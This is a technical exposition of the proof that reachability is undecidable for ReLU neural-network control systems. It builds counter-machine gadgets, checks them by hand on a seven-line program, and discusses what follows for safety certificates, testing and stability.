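The gadgets run in parallel, so they all read the same value of pc. If they ran one after another, each passing its outputs to the next, a single pass could carry out several instructions. For example, if the gadget for line 0 raised pc to 1, pc would then match the line number of the gadget for line 1, which would run as well. The network would also get deeper with every line added to the program.

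Schilling and Zimmermann therefore run all k − 1 gadgets in parallel. Each one receives the original configuration, so at most one of them is active. It remains to extract a single configuration from k − 1 sets of outputs. Let v be one of the three input values and v′ its correct next value. The active gadget outputs v′ and the other k − 2 gadgets output v, so the sum of all the outputs is

v′ + (k − 2)v.

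The last layer computes this sum and subtracts (k − 2)v, which leaves v′. A carrier passes the original v through all the hidden layers for this subtraction. Each of the three output neurons has a weight of 1 for every gadget and −(k − 2) for the carrier, as in the paper's drawing of the complete network.

Another way to see this is to write I_ℓ(v) for the output of the gadget for line ℓ. There are k − 1 gadgets, so

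the sum of all I_ℓ(v), minus (k − 2)v = v + the sum of all differences I_ℓ(v) − v.

Each difference is the change that one gadget makes, which is zero if the gadget is inactive. The network adds up all the changes, so it doesn't have to select the right gadget. By contrast, the construction in *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* computes the result of every possible counter update in parallel and then uses a selector to pick the correct one.

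The seven-line program has six gadgets, so the last layer subtracts 5v from each sum. Five of the gadgets output c_0 with at most an indicator added, and the DEC gadget on line 3 outputs max(c_0 − a_3, 0). After the subtraction, the whole network comes down to three formulas:

c_0′ = a_0 + a_1 + max(c_0 − a_3, 0)

c_1′ = c_1 + a_4

pc′ = pc + a_0 + a_1 + a_2 + a_3 + a_4 + 3g_2 − 3a_5

The coefficient 3 on g_2 encodes the jump from line 2 to line 6 and equals 6 − 2 − 1. The coefficient −3 on a_5 encodes the GOTO from line 5 back to line 2.

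### What happens at STOP

A two-counter machine has no next configuration once it reaches STOP, but a network always computes an output. The STOP line, k − 1, has no gadget and no indicator. When pc = k − 1, all the indicators are 0 and each of the k − 1 gadgets outputs its input v. Their outputs sum to (k − 1)v, and subtracting (k − 2)v leaves v. The network therefore maps a stopped configuration to itself, so the configuration is a fixed point. A finite run of the machine becomes an infinite run of the control system that eventually stays in one state.

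The target set has to refer to the line number, because the state can stop changing even when the program hasn't halted. In the two-line program 0 GOTO(0); 1 STOP, the machine stays on line 0 forever, yet (0, 0, 0) is a fixed point of its network. We therefore can't detect halting the way Hyötyniemi reads the result of a computation, by running his network until it settles in a fixed point.

### Counting the layers

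The indicators take three layers. The instructions also take three, because JZ has to compute z_ℓ, then g_ℓ, and then the new line number. The other gadgets need only one layer, and carriers pass their results forward until JZ's result is ready. The subtraction adds the output layer, for a total of 3 + 3 + 1 = 7. The slides of Schilling's talk give the same total.

In the table below, j is the number of JZ instructions in the program. The last column gives the number of neurons, including three carriers per hidden layer for pc, c_0 and c_1.

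| Layer | New values | Other values carried | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | h_1 for each line | none | k + 2 |
| 2 | h_2 for each line | h_1 | 2k + 1 |
| 3 | a_ℓ for each line | none | k + 2 |
| 4 | z_ℓ for each JZ | a_ℓ | k + 2 + j |
| 5 | g_ℓ for each JZ | a_ℓ | k + 2 + j |
| 6 | c_0′, c_1′ and pc′ for each gadget | none | 3k |
| 7 (output) | the three corrected sums | none | 3 |

The network has six hidden layers, regardless of the program's length, and 9k + 9 + 2j hidden neurons. The seven-line program has one JZ, so its network has 74 hidden neurons. Schilling and Zimmermann give the width of the first layer as k + 1, one less than in the table. We can match this by leaving out the carrier for pc, since the h_1 neuron for line 1 already computes max(pc, 0) = pc. The network could be made much smaller, with fewer layers, but the plain version is easier to check.

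### The start and the target

Every run of the machine begins at (0, 0, 0), so the initial set X_0 contains only that point.

The target set φ contains the states with pc = k − 1, the line number of STOP. The constraints pc ≤ k − 1 and −pc ≤ −(k − 1) are enough to define it. Schilling and Zimmermann at first also require c_0 ≥ 0 and c_1 ≥ 0, but these constraints are redundant because the counters can't become negative in a run from (0, 0, 0). They then note that constraining a single output neuron is sufficient.

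For the seven-line program, the question is whether the system ever gets from (0, 0, 0) to a state with pc = 6. (The slides number the lines from 1, so there the program counter starts at 1, and the multiple to subtract and the target line look different too.)

With the copying plant, each turn of the loop is one pass through the network. If each pass matches one step of the machine, which we still have to prove, the system reaches φ exactly when the program halts.

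The algorithm that translates a program into such a system goes through the program once and writes the gadget for each line. The gadget's weights depend only on the instruction, its line number and the line it jumps to. The number k then determines the target and the weights of the output layer. The algorithm never runs the program, so it finishes even if the program would run forever.

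## Checking the network on a seven-line program

The seven-line program from the section on choosing the machine puts 2 into counter 0, moves it to counter 1 and stops after 11 steps. Since k = 7, its network has six gadgets, and the output layer subtracts five copies of each input. Three of the 11 passes cover everything the network has to do: an addition, the jump back to the start of the loop, and the final jump to STOP. Each state is a triple (pc, c_0, c_1).

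### Three passes by hand

After four passes the state is (4, 1, 0), and line 4 is INC(1). Each row below shows the indicator neurons for one line and the output of that line's gadget.

| Line | h_1 | h_2 | a_ℓ | Gadget output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 INC(0) | 5 | 4 | 0 | (4, 1, 0) |
| 1 INC(0) | 4 | 3 | 0 | (4, 1, 0) |
| 2 JZ(0, 6) | 3 | 2 | 0 | (4, 1, 0) |
| 3 DEC(0) | 2 | 1 | 0 | (4, 1, 0) |
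| 4 INC(1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | (5, 1, 1) |
| 5 GOTO(2) | 0 | 0 | 0 | (4, 1, 0) |

On line 0, for instance, h_1 − 2h_2 is 5 − 8 = −3, which the ReLU turns into 0. The JZ gadget has two more neurons, z_2 = max(1 − 1, 0) = 0 and g_2 = max(0 + 0 − 1, 0) = 0, so it doesn't jump. The six outputs add up to (25, 6, 1). Subtracting five times the input, (20, 5, 0), leaves (5, 1, 1), which is the correct next configuration.

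The next pass has to jump from line 5 to line 2. For lines 0 to 5, h_1 is now 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and h_2 is 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, so only a_5 is 1. The GOTO gadget returns pc = 5 + (2 − 5)·1 = 2, and the other five gadgets return pc = 5. The pc outputs sum to 27, and subtracting 25 gives 2. Each counter is 1 in all six outputs, so its new value is 6 − 5 = 1, and the new state is (2, 1, 1).

The machine needed GOTO for this jump. Dudenhefner (2022), in *Certified Decision Procedures for Two-Counter Machines*, found the same gap in the instruction list in Minsky's 1967 book, which Schilling and Zimmermann cite. The book's table of instructions has only jumps on zero. Minsky adds an unconditional jump three chapters later, where he needs it for two counters. A reader who took the instructions from the table and the theorem from the later chapter would end up with this mismatch. Dudenhefner also wrote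 a procedure that decides halting for two-counter machines with the instructions in the table, and verified it in the proof assistant Coq.

Four passes later the state is (2, 0, 2), and the zero test on line 2 should succeed. The values of h_1 are 3, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0 and those of h_2 are 2, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, so only a_2 is 1. This time counter 0 is empty:

z_2 = max(1 − 0, 0) = 1

g_2 = max(1 + 1 − 1, 0) = 1

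pc′ = 2 + 1 + 3·1 = 6

The other five gadgets return pc = 2, so the output layer computes 16 − 10 = 6. Counter 0 stays at 0, and counter 1 is 12 − 10 = 2. The system has reached (6, 0, 2), which is in the target set.

The network keeps running after that. In the twelfth pass, h_1 takes the values 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and h_2 takes the values 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, so h_1 − 2h_2 is never positive and every indicator is 0. Counter 0 is still empty, so z_2 is 1, but g_2 = max(1 + 0 − 1, 0) = 0 and the JZ gadget stays inactive. All six gadgets return their input, so the output is (36 − 30, 0, 12 − 10) = (6, 0, 2) again, as it is in every later pass.

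### The proof for every program

A correct run of one program doesn't show that the network works for others. For the general case, Schilling and Zimmermann write that the gadgets are "easy to verify" and leave out the induction, as authors in this field often do. Hooper, in a 1966 undecidability proof, called the missing case analysis "a rather tedious insult to the alert, qualified reader". *Constructive Many-one Reduction from the Halting Problem to Semi-unification (Extended Version)* (Dudenhefner, 2022) quotes this remark and gives a variant of Hooper's construction in full, checked by Coq. The case analysis for the network is short.

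We start with a single pass.

> If the state is a configuration (ℓ, c_0, c_1) with ℓ < k − 1, the next state is its successor. If ℓ = k − 1, the next state is the same configuration.

Suppose first that ℓ < k − 1. By the table of gadget outputs in the previous section, the gadget for line ℓ outputs the successor and the other k − 2 gadgets return their input. The output layer subtracts these k − 2 copies of the input, which leaves the successor.

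If ℓ = k − 1, the machine is at STOP, and the previous section showed that such a configuration is a fixed point.

Now for the whole run. Let γ_0 = (0, 0, 0), γ_1, γ_2 and so on be the configurations of the machine. We claim that N^t(0, 0, 0) = γ_t for every t up to the step at which the machine stops, or for every t if it never stops. For t = 0 both sides are (0, 0, 0). If the claim holds for t and γ_t is not on the STOP line, then

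N^(t+1)(0, 0, 0) = N(γ_t) = γ_(t+1).

The successor is also a configuration, with a line number between 0 and k − 1 and two non-negative integer counters, so the one-pass statement applies to it too.

The argument depends on three properties of the state and the gadgets:

- All inputs are whole numbers. This makes a_ℓ and z_ℓ exactly 0 or 1. (Starting points that are not whole numbers need a separate treatment.)
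- No value is negative. Otherwise the carriers, which are ReLU neurons, would not pass it on unchanged, and neither would an inactive DEC. A negative counter would also make z_ℓ larger than 1, which could set off a JZ gadget on the wrong line.
- Exactly one gadget is active before STOP. With two active gadgets, a single pass would carry out two instructions.

*A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks* (Bates, 2026) also relies on the last property. The library turns a description of a Turing machine into the weights of a network that simulates one machine step per forward pass. Each pair of machine state and tape symbol has its own neuron to detect it. Exactly one of these neurons is active at each step, so the next layer can add up their contributions, which saves a layer.

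Other simulations have the same kind of proof but may need several passes per step. Hyötyniemi defines "legal" network states, which correspond to snapshots of the program, and shows that each instruction leads from one legal state to another. But a conditional jump takes several passes, and the states in between are not snapshots. For the Turing machine network of Bournez and colleagues, the equation holds after C·t passes, where C is a constant that depends on the machine. Our network takes one pass per instruction, so there are no intermediate states to keep out of the target.

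So the machine halts exactly when the system reaches pc = k − 1. If the machine halts after T steps, γ_T is on line k − 1, so the system is in the target after T passes. If the machine never halts, the state after t passes is γ_t for every t, and none of these configurations is on line k − 1. An algorithm that decided reachability would therefore decide halting for two-counter machines with GOTO, which is impossible. This proves the theorem for the copying plant.

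### Ways to get the construction wrong

Most mistakes in the construction show up within a few passes. The runs below use the seven-line program unless stated otherwise.

- Subtracting k − 1 copies instead of k − 2. The network then outputs v′ − v, the change, instead of the new value. The first pass still looks right, because the inputs are all 0, and gives (1, 1, 0). The second pass should give (2, 2, 0) but gives (1, 1, 0) again, and the system stays there forever. The slides of Schilling's talk do subtract k − 1, and correctly so, because k there counts only the lines with gadgets. In that numbering our program has k = 6, starts at pc = 1 and has the target pc = 7. Mixing the two conventions produces this error.

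- A jump offset that is wrong by one. If we give the GOTO on line 5 the weight ℓ′ − ℓ − 1, which belongs to JZ, the system goes from (5, 1, 1) to line 1 instead of line 2. It then adds 1 to counter 0 in every round, just before line 3 subtracts it, so the loop never ends and counter 1 grows without limit. If the weight in the JZ gadget is 4 instead of 3, the last jump overshoots to (7, 0, 2). No line has the number 7, so the state stops changing just outside the target.

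- A gadget for STOP. Suppose we add a seventh gadget that copies its input, and still subtract five copies. The network now outputs v′ + v, and the run is (0, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0), (3, 3, 0), (7, 5, 0), (14, 10, 0). It has skipped line 6, and from (7, 5, 0) on every pass doubles the state. If we subtract six copies but let the STOP gadget add 1 to pc, the system reaches line 6 after 11 passes and then moves on to line 7. Reachability asks only for one visit, so the answer is still right, but a test that looks only at the final state would miss it.

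- Counters that can go below zero. This happens if we leave out the ReLU in DEC. The seven-line program doesn't reveal the mistake, because line 2 always tests the counter before line 3 lowers it. If we change line 0 to DEC(0), the first pass gives (1, −1, 0). The full network repairs this at once, since the carriers in its first layer turn −1 back into 0. A script that evaluates the short formulas directly has no such protection. It computes z_2 = 2 and g_2 = 1 although the machine is on line 1, so the inactive JZ gadget adds 3 to pc and the next state is (5, 0, 0). The script stops at (6, 0, 0), whereas the correct run ends at (6, 0, 1).

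- A target that contains a non-halting line. With pc ≥ 5 in place of pc = 6, the target includes the GOTO line, and the system reaches it after five passes. If we write only pc ≤ 6 and forget the other inequality, the starting point is already in the target, so the answer is "yes" for every program. The loops and overshoots above make a program that halts look as if it doesn't. A target that is too large has the opposite effect.

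### A run that never reaches the target

Suppose we replace DEC(0) on line 3 by INC(0). In the network this changes a single weight, the one from a_3 to counter 0, from −1 to 1. The first three passes are the same as before and lead to (3, 2, 0). After that the runs separate:

| Pass | With DEC(0) on line 3 | With INC(0) on line 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | (3, 2, 0) | (3, 2, 0) |
| 4 | (4, 1, 0) | (4, 3, 0) |
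| 5 | (5, 1, 1) | (5, 3, 1) |
| 6 | (2, 1, 1) | (2, 3, 1) |
| 10 | (2, 0, 2) | (2, 4, 2) |
| 11 | (6, 0, 2) | (3, 4, 2) |

In the new run, the state after 4n + 2 passes is (2, n + 2, n). Counter 0 is at least 2 whenever the system tests it, so the test never succeeds and the system never reaches line 6. We know this because the formula holds for every n. A simulation computes one state at a time, and after 1,000,002 passes it has reached (2, 250002, 250000) but still hasn't shown whether the system ever reaches line 6.

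Setting a limit on the number of passes would not settle the matter either, however large the limit. If the original program begins with m INC lines instead of two, and we renumber its jumps to match, it halts after 5m + 1 steps. For m = 200,000 that is 1,000,001 steps, so a simulation limited to a million passes would stop one pass too early.

Sometimes a simulation can detect an endless run. Dudenhefner gives a two-line machine that adds 1 to a counter, subtracts it again and jumps back to the start. Its configuration repeats after two steps, so a simulator that stores earlier configurations can detect that the machine never halts. In our modified program, no configuration repeats because counter 1 keeps growing.

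A growing counter doesn't show that a program will run forever, since a program that halts may first count very high. Dudenhefner's proof includes machines that multiply a single counter by fractions such as 3/2. A run of one of these machines halts exactly when its counter stays below some limit. The halting problem for these machines is undecidable, so no algorithm can tell in every case whether the counter will stay bounded.

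## What the theorem says about safety, proofs of safety and testing

The construction proves the following statement.

For any algorithm that tries to decide reachability, there is a neural-network control system, with an initial and a target polyhedron, on which the algorithm gives a wrong answer or never stops.

The system that an algorithm fails on depends on the algorithm. No single system makes every algorithm fail, because each system has an answer and some program prints it. But every algorithm fails on infinitely many systems. If it failed on only finitely many, we could add a table with the right answers for those, and the repaired algorithm would decide the problem.

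Given any algorithm V for deciding reachability, we can construct a system on which it gives a wrong answer or none. Let E be a program that takes the text of a program p, translates the computation "run p on its own text" into a two-counter machine and then into a control system, and runs V on that system. E loops forever if V returns "reachable" and halts if V returns "unreachable". Now let S be the control system for E running on its own text, so that S reaches its target exactly when E halts. If V returns "reachable" for S, E loops and S never reaches its target. If V returns "unreachable", E halts and S reaches it. V can avoid a mistake only by never answering, in which case E also runs forever and S is safe. A verifier that never makes a mistake therefore gives no answer for at least one safe system, which we can write down.

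The failures occur even among the networks from the proof, which have whole-number weights, three inputs and six hidden layers, and even though we know what each neuron in them is for.

The theorem doesn't show how often a verifier will fail on trained networks. We compute the weights in the proof from a program, and there is no particular reason to expect training to produce them. Bournez and colleagues note that their own hardness results also concern the worst case and don't explain how verification tools behave on trained networks. The theorem doesn't rule out a tool that handles every controller an engineer will ever want to use.

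### One network for all programs

So far, each program has had its own network, but one network is enough. By Minsky's theorem, there is a universal two-counter machine U that can imitate any Turing machine on any tape if counter 0 starts at the right number n. The earlier construction set counter 0 to n with n lines of INC(0). We can leave these lines out and start the control system at (0, n, 0) instead. The proof that each pass matches one step works for every configuration, so it still applies.

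Let N_U be the network for U. The network, the copying plant and the target are now fixed, and only n varies. Given a Turing machine and its tape, we can compute the corresponding n, so an algorithm that decides for every n whether N_U leads from (0, n, 0) into the target would solve the halting problem. Even a verifier written specifically for this controller would therefore fail for infinitely many starting points.

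Bournez and colleagues obtain a fixed network in the same way from a universal Turing machine. Their starting point is in a four-dimensional unit cube, and the digits of its coordinates encode the program and its input. For N_U, the size of n encodes both.

Some fixed networks are easier. The network for the seven-line program halts from (0, n, 0) after exactly 4n + 11 passes, so the answer for this network is always "yes".

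Tests of limited length also can't establish safety in general, even for the fixed network N_U. Suppose we test N_U from (0, n, 0) for f(n) passes, where f is any computable function, such as 2^n or one that grows faster. If every run that ever enters the target did so within f(n) passes, we could decide the reachability problem by running the test and answering "no" when it ended without a hit. So for infinitely many n, the system passes the test and enters the target later.

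### Searching for a bad state

If the system has only one starting point, we can find out that it is unsafe by simulating it. The weights are rational, so a computer can calculate each state exactly and check whether it lies in the target. If the initial set is a polyhedron with infinitely many points, we have to compute the image of the whole set at each step. We can do this because a ReLU network maps a polyhedron to a finite union of polyhedra, as Schilling and Zimmermann recall. For the copying plant, the procedure is as follows.

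1. Make a list that contains only X_0.
2. Use linear programming to check whether any polyhedron on the list has a point in common with φ. If so, answer "reachable" and stop.
3. Split each polyhedron according to which hidden neurons are active, as for a single pass. The pieces are polyhedra too, and on each one the network computes a single affine function (a weighted sum plus a constant for each output).
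4. Replace each piece by its image under this function, which is again a polyhedron, and return to step 2 with the new list.

After k rounds, the list covers exactly the states the system can reach in k steps. If some starting state leads into the target, the procedure detects this after finitely many rounds.

A network with one input and two hidden neurons is enough to show it at work. Let

N(x) = 2·max(x, 0) − 4·max(x − ½, 0),

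which is 2x for x between 0 and ½, and 2 − 2x for x between ½ and 1. The system starts somewhere between 0.4 and 0.45, and the bad states are those with x ≤ 0.1.

| Step | States the system can reach |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 to 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.8 to 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.4 to 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.8 to 1, and 0.4 to 1 |
| 5 | 0 to 0.4, 0.8 to 1, and 0 to 1 |

The interval at step 3 contains 0.5, so the procedure splits it there, and the two pieces have different images. At step 5 the system can reach a bad state, 0. Tracing backwards from 0 gives a starting state of 0.4375, which leads to 0 through 0.875, 0.25, 0.5 and 1.

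Simulation from a few chosen starting points could easily have missed this. From 0.4, the system alternates between 0.4 and 0.8 forever. The runs from 0.45 and from the midpoint, 0.425, end up in the same cycle without reaching a bad state. Testing both ends and the middle would therefore find no bad state, however long the tests ran, even though an eighth of the initial interval leads to one in exactly five steps.

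For other plants, we have to keep each state together with its own control input. In the cruise control from the first section, speeds from 20 to 28 lead to inputs from 0.5 to 2.5. The car receives the input 2.5 only at speed 20, and the speeds after one step run from 22.5 to 28.5. If we forgot which input belongs to which speed, we would add 2.5 to 28 and wrongly conclude that the car can reach 30.5. On each piece, u is an affine function of x, so the pairs (x, u) form a polyhedron to which the procedure can apply the plant. The procedure works for any plant that turns such a polyhedron into a finite union of polyhedra that we can compute.

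### Automata that read real numbers

Schilling and Zimmermann prove a more general version with Büchi automata. A Büchi automaton has finitely many states and reads an infinite word letter by letter. It may have a choice of moves, and it accepts the word if some sequence of moves passes through an accepting state infinitely often. In Bollig's two-state example, reading a 1 leads to the accepting state and reading a 0 leads to the other, so the automaton accepts exactly the words that contain infinitely many 1s.

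A real number becomes an infinite word if we write it in binary, with a sign in front. In Sälzer, Alsmann and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying And Interpreting Neural Networks using Finite Automata*, the number 12 can be +1100.000… or +1011.111…, just as 1 equals 0.999… in decimal. To handle several numbers, the automaton reads them in parallel, one digit of each at a time, with the points aligned. The pair −13.5 and 20⅔, for example, takes the form

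−01101.1000…

+10100.1010…

An automaton can check an addition this way even though it reads from the left and carries come from the right. For two non-negative numbers, it guesses at each position whether a carry will arrive from the next position, and checks the guess when it gets there. It only has to store one carry, so two states are enough for the digits. To check a ReLU, an automaton reads the sign of the input. The output must equal the input if the sign is plus, and must be 0 if it is minus. Another automaton recognises when two different words represent the same number.

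Sälzer and colleagues combine such parts, together with multiplication by constants, into one automaton for a whole network. It accepts exactly the words that pair an input with the network's output for that input. The automaton can be exponentially larger than the network. An algorithm can check whether the automaton accepts any word by looking for an accepting state that it can reach and later return to. This takes time proportional to the number of states.

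To cover a whole control loop, Schilling and Zimmermann make the network's automaton copy its input x, because the plant needs x as well as u. They connect this automaton to one for the plant to describe one turn of the loop, and connect k copies of the result to describe k turns. They then restrict the first state to X_0 and the last to φ, and check whether the automaton still accepts a word. Repeating this for k = 0, 1, 2, ... semi-decides reachability for every plant that a Büchi automaton can describe.

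One such class is the multi-mode linear plants, which have finitely many modes, like the gears of a car. In each mode the next state is x′ = Ax + Bu + c, where A and B are fixed rational matrices and c is a fixed rational vector. Linear conditions on x′ and u determine the next mode. Schilling and Zimmermann mention adaptive cruise control as an application. The mountain car is not in this class because its plant contains a cosine.

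The initial and target sets can also be more general than polyhedra. The set of whole numbers is allowed, for example, because an automaton can recognize it by checking that the digits after the point are all 0 or all 1. If N_U reaches its target from (0, n, 0) for at least one whole number n, the procedure would therefore find such an n.

### Why some safe systems have no certificate

No such search exists for safety, not even with the copying plant. If some procedure stopped with the answer "safe" on exactly the safe systems, we could alternate between running it and searching for a bad state. One of the two would always stop, so we would have an algorithm for an undecidable problem.

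This limits what proofs of safety can achieve. A certificate is a finite text with a checking program that always stops and accepts the text only if the system is safe. One example is a polyhedral inductive invariant, which is a polyhedron I that contains X_0, contains no bad state, and has the property that every step from a point in I ends in I. To check the last condition for the copying plant, we ask, for each linear constraint that defines I, whether the network maps some point of I to a point that violates the constraint. Each question concerns a single pass through the network, so an algorithm can answer it.

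Suppose that every safe system had a certificate of safety of some kind that an algorithm can check. An algorithm could then go through all finite texts in order of length, checking whether each is a certificate for the given system and searching one more step ahead for a bad state after each check. It would eventually find a certificate if the system is safe and a bad state if it is unsafe. This would decide reachability, which is impossible, so some safe system has no certificate of this kind.

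The argument works for any form of certificate, including formal proofs and the certificates that engineers use for real controllers. If the usual axioms of set theory are consistent, some control system with whole-number weights is safe but cannot be proved safe from those axioms. This is a version of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. If we add the safety of that system as a new axiom, the same argument produces another safe system that cannot be proved safe from the enlarged set of axioms.

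One change to the seven-line program gives a safe system that no single polyhedron can certify. When we replaced DEC(0) by INC(0) on line 3, the system became safe, because counter 0 is at least 2 whenever line 2 tests it. Suppose I is a polyhedral invariant for this system. It contains (0, 0, 0) and (3, 2, 0), since the run passes through both. A polyhedron contains the whole line segment between any two of its points, so I also contains (2, 4/3, 0), which is two thirds of the way along. The machine never visits this point, but I must also contain every state the system would reach from it.

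The network maps (2, 4/3, 0) to (3, 4/3, 0). Two thirds of that is (2, 8/9, 0), which is in I for the same reason. Counter 0 is now below 1, so the zero test partly succeeds, with z_2 = 1/9, and the network outputs (3⅓, 8/9, 0). We can repeat these two steps, moving back towards the origin until pc is 2 and then applying the network. Each round changes counter 0 from a to 2a/(6 − 3a), which is at most 0.6a from here on. The points in I therefore approach (2, 0, 0). Since a polyhedron includes its boundary, (2, 0, 0) is also in I, and the network maps it to (6, 0, 0), a bad state. So no polyhedral invariant exists.

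The union of six polyhedra does form an invariant. Two are the single points (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0). The other four correspond to lines 2 to 5, and each contains all states with that line number, c_0 ≥ 2 and c_1 ≥ 0. An algorithm can still check a finite union of polyhedra, so some safe system has no certificate of this richer kind either.

It may be impossible to know in advance whether there is an invariant to find. Monniaux (2026), in *The existence of polyhedral invariants is undecidable for linear systems*, proved this for programs that use only linear arithmetic and invariants made of one polyhedron for each program location. He translates a counter machine into a program that never reaches its bad location, whether or not the machine halts. The program tracks the number of steps t and the sum 1 + 2 + … + t, so these pairs of values lie on a parabola.

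If the machine halts, there are only finitely many of these points, and polyhedra can fit closely enough around them. If it runs forever, one of the polyhedra must contain infinitely many of them. That polyhedron extends to infinity in a straight line while the parabola curves upwards, so it also contains points below the parabola, from which the program leads to the bad location. A polyhedral proof of safety therefore exists exactly when the machine halts. Trying all candidates will find a proof if there is one, but no algorithm can decide in every case whether one exists. Fijalkow, Lefaucheux and colleagues (2019), in *On the Monniaux Problem in Abstract Interpretation*, had shown that the question is also undecidable for unions of polyhedra and affine programs without tests, but decidable for simple linear loops.

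The two parallel searches do work for some systems with infinitely many states. A vector addition system starts with a list of non-negative whole numbers and repeatedly adds one of finitely many fixed vectors, as long as no entry becomes negative. *The General Vector Addition System Reachability Problem by Presburger Inductive Invariants* (Leroux, 2010) proves that whenever such a system cannot reach a given state, some semilinear inductive invariant shows this. A semilinear set is a finite union of sets that each consist of a base point plus any whole-number multiples of certain vectors, and an algorithm can check whether such a set is an inductive invariant that excludes the given state.

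Bizière, Leroux and Sutre (2026), in *A Forward-Only Construction of Semilinear Inductive Invariants for VAS*, give an example of a vector addition system that starts at 0 and adds 5 or 6 at each step. To show that it never reaches 14, they use the set of all whole numbers except 1, 2, 3, 4, 7, 8, 9, 13 and 14. The set contains 0, and adding 5 or 6 to a member always gives another member. A vector addition system has counters, like a two-counter machine, but it cannot test whether a counter is zero.

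### Stability and other long-run questions

Some questions about a system's distant future are undecidable even though they involve no bad states, such as whether a run ever settles in a fixed point. We can show this with the counter-machine network. A state before STOP can be a fixed point only if a line jumps to itself, and we can replace every such jump with a jump to an extra line that jumps back. The run from (0, 0, 0) then settles exactly when the program halts.

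Control engineers more often ask about stability. Take the desired state to be 0. A system is globally asymptotically stable if every run converges to 0, whatever its starting point, and runs that start close enough to 0 stay close to it. Eduardo Sontag conjectured that no algorithm can decide this for saturated linear systems, which have the form

x_{t+1} = σ(Ax_t),

where A is a square matrix of rational numbers and σ replaces every entry above 1 by 1 and every entry below −1 by −1. Blondel, Bournez and colleagues (2001), in *The stability of saturated linear dynamical systems is undecidable*, proved him right. Given A, no algorithm can decide whether the system is

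- globally convergent, so that every run converges to 0;
- globally asymptotically stable;
- mortal, so that every run reaches 0 exactly after finitely many steps; or
- nilpotent, so that a single number of steps is enough for all starting points.

The theorem puts no limit on the size of A. For continuous functions made of finitely many affine pieces, the same four questions are undecidable in three dimensions and decidable in one. The paper leaves the two-dimensional case open.

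Korda (2021), in *Stability and performance verification of dynamical systems controlled by neural networks*, carried the result over to neural controllers with a short identity:

σ(y) = max(y + 1, 0) − max(y − 1, 0) − 1.

A ReLU network with one hidden layer can therefore compute σ(Ax), and with the copying plant it forms the same system as before. So stability is undecidable even for linear plants with a ReLU controller.

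These results need more than a simulation of a machine from one starting point, because stability concerns all starting points. The corresponding question for a machine is whether it halts from every configuration, including those that no normal run would reach. For two-counter machines, *Deciding stability and mortality of piecewise affine dynamical systems* (Blondel, Bournez and colleagues, 2000) reduces the ordinary halting problem to this one by adding a timer. The new machine runs the old one from a fixed configuration s under a time limit. When the time is up, it doubles the limit and starts again from s. If the old machine halts from s, the limit eventually becomes long enough for it to finish, so the new machine halts from every configuration. If not, the new machine restarts forever.

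For stability of saturated linear systems, the asymmetry between "yes" and "no" is the reverse of the one for safety, because a search can confirm that a system is stable, as Sontag observed. The search first checks that the system without σ is stable, which is a standard calculation on A, and then computes the image of the cube [−1, 1]^n under one step, two steps and so on. If one of these images lies strictly inside the cube, σ changes nothing from then on, and every run converges to 0 as it would in the linear system. For a stable system, this happens after finitely many steps.

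Instability has no complete set of certificates. A repeating run that doesn't stay at 0 proves that a system is unstable, and Alexander Megretski pointed out that a search can find such a run if one exists. If every unstable system had one, running this search in parallel with the search for a proof of stability would decide stability. Since stability is undecidable, Blondel and colleagues conclude that some unstable systems have no such run.

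If a linear system in n dimensions is nilpotent, every run reaches 0 within n steps. For saturated linear systems, no computable function of n gives such a bound. For infinitely many n, some nilpotent saturated system still hasn't brought every start to 0 after 2^n steps, and the same is true with any other computable function in place of 2^n.

Korda draws a similar conclusion about his own method of proving stability, in which he searches for a polynomial that decreases along every run. He can keep raising the polynomial's degree, but no program can compute from the plant and the weights a degree at which a failed search would prove the system unstable.

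## Fewer layers, other plants and other activations

The proof uses an unusual system, with six hidden layers of ReLU neurons in its network and a plant that only copies. Reachability is still undecidable with a shallower network and with many realistic plants. The known results for smooth activation functions are less complete.

### Stacking the layers

Reachability is undecidable even when the network has three inputs and outputs, whole-number weights and six hidden layers, as in the construction above (Schilling and Zimmermann, Corollary 1). Adding GOTO doesn't change this.

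Corollary 2 needs only one hidden layer. Participants at the 2023 conference where Schilling presented the theorem had suggested the question of whether one is enough. The construction spreads one pass through the old network N over seven passes through a new network N′. Call the layers of N L_1 to L_7, where L_7 is the output layer. N′ places all seven side by side in one wide hidden layer, as separate tracks with their own inputs and outputs. In every pass, track 1 applies L_1, track 2 applies L_2, and so on. The output of each track becomes the input of the next track in the following pass, and the output of track 7 returns to track 1. After seven passes, the successor of a configuration that started in track 1 arrives back in track 1.

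The other six tracks also compute, from whatever values they started with, and one of these meaningless computations could output the line number of STOP. To rule this out, Schilling and Zimmermann add a modulo-7 counter, made of seven more state variables that start at (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). Each pass moves the 1 one place along, so it returns to the first place every seven passes. The target now requires both pc = k − 1 and a 1 in the first place, so it can be reached only when the number of passes is a multiple of seven.

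With the modulo-7 counter, the target has two equations, but Corollary 2 states that a target fixing only one output is enough. We can remove the counter by choosing better starting values. We give each track the values that its layer would receive if N were processing (0, 0, 0). All seven circulating computations are then runs of the same program, staggered by one pass. After the start, each configuration appears in track 1 seven times in a row, and pc = k − 1 appears there exactly when the program halts.

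Stacking enlarges the state, because every value that N passes from one layer to the next becomes a state variable of the new system. For the seven-line program, that makes 77 state variables, or 84 with the modulo-7 counter, and a longer program needs more.

### Two hidden layers in three dimensions

We can also shorten the network without enlarging the state. The original line indicator took three layers because its last neuron had to cut off negative numbers. A third count removes the need for this:

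a_ℓ = max(pc − ℓ + 1, 0) − 2·max(pc − ℓ, 0) + max(pc − ℓ − 1, 0).

Below line ℓ all three terms are 0, and on line ℓ they give 1 − 0 + 0 = 1. On line ℓ + m, for m ≥ 1, they give (m + 1) − 2m + (m − 1) = 0. The indicator is now a weighted sum of first-layer neurons, so it doesn't need its own neuron, and any second-layer neuron can include it by absorbing those weights into its input weights. The indicators for neighbouring lines also share neurons, since every indicator uses terms of the form max(pc − j, 0), with j between −1 and k − 1.

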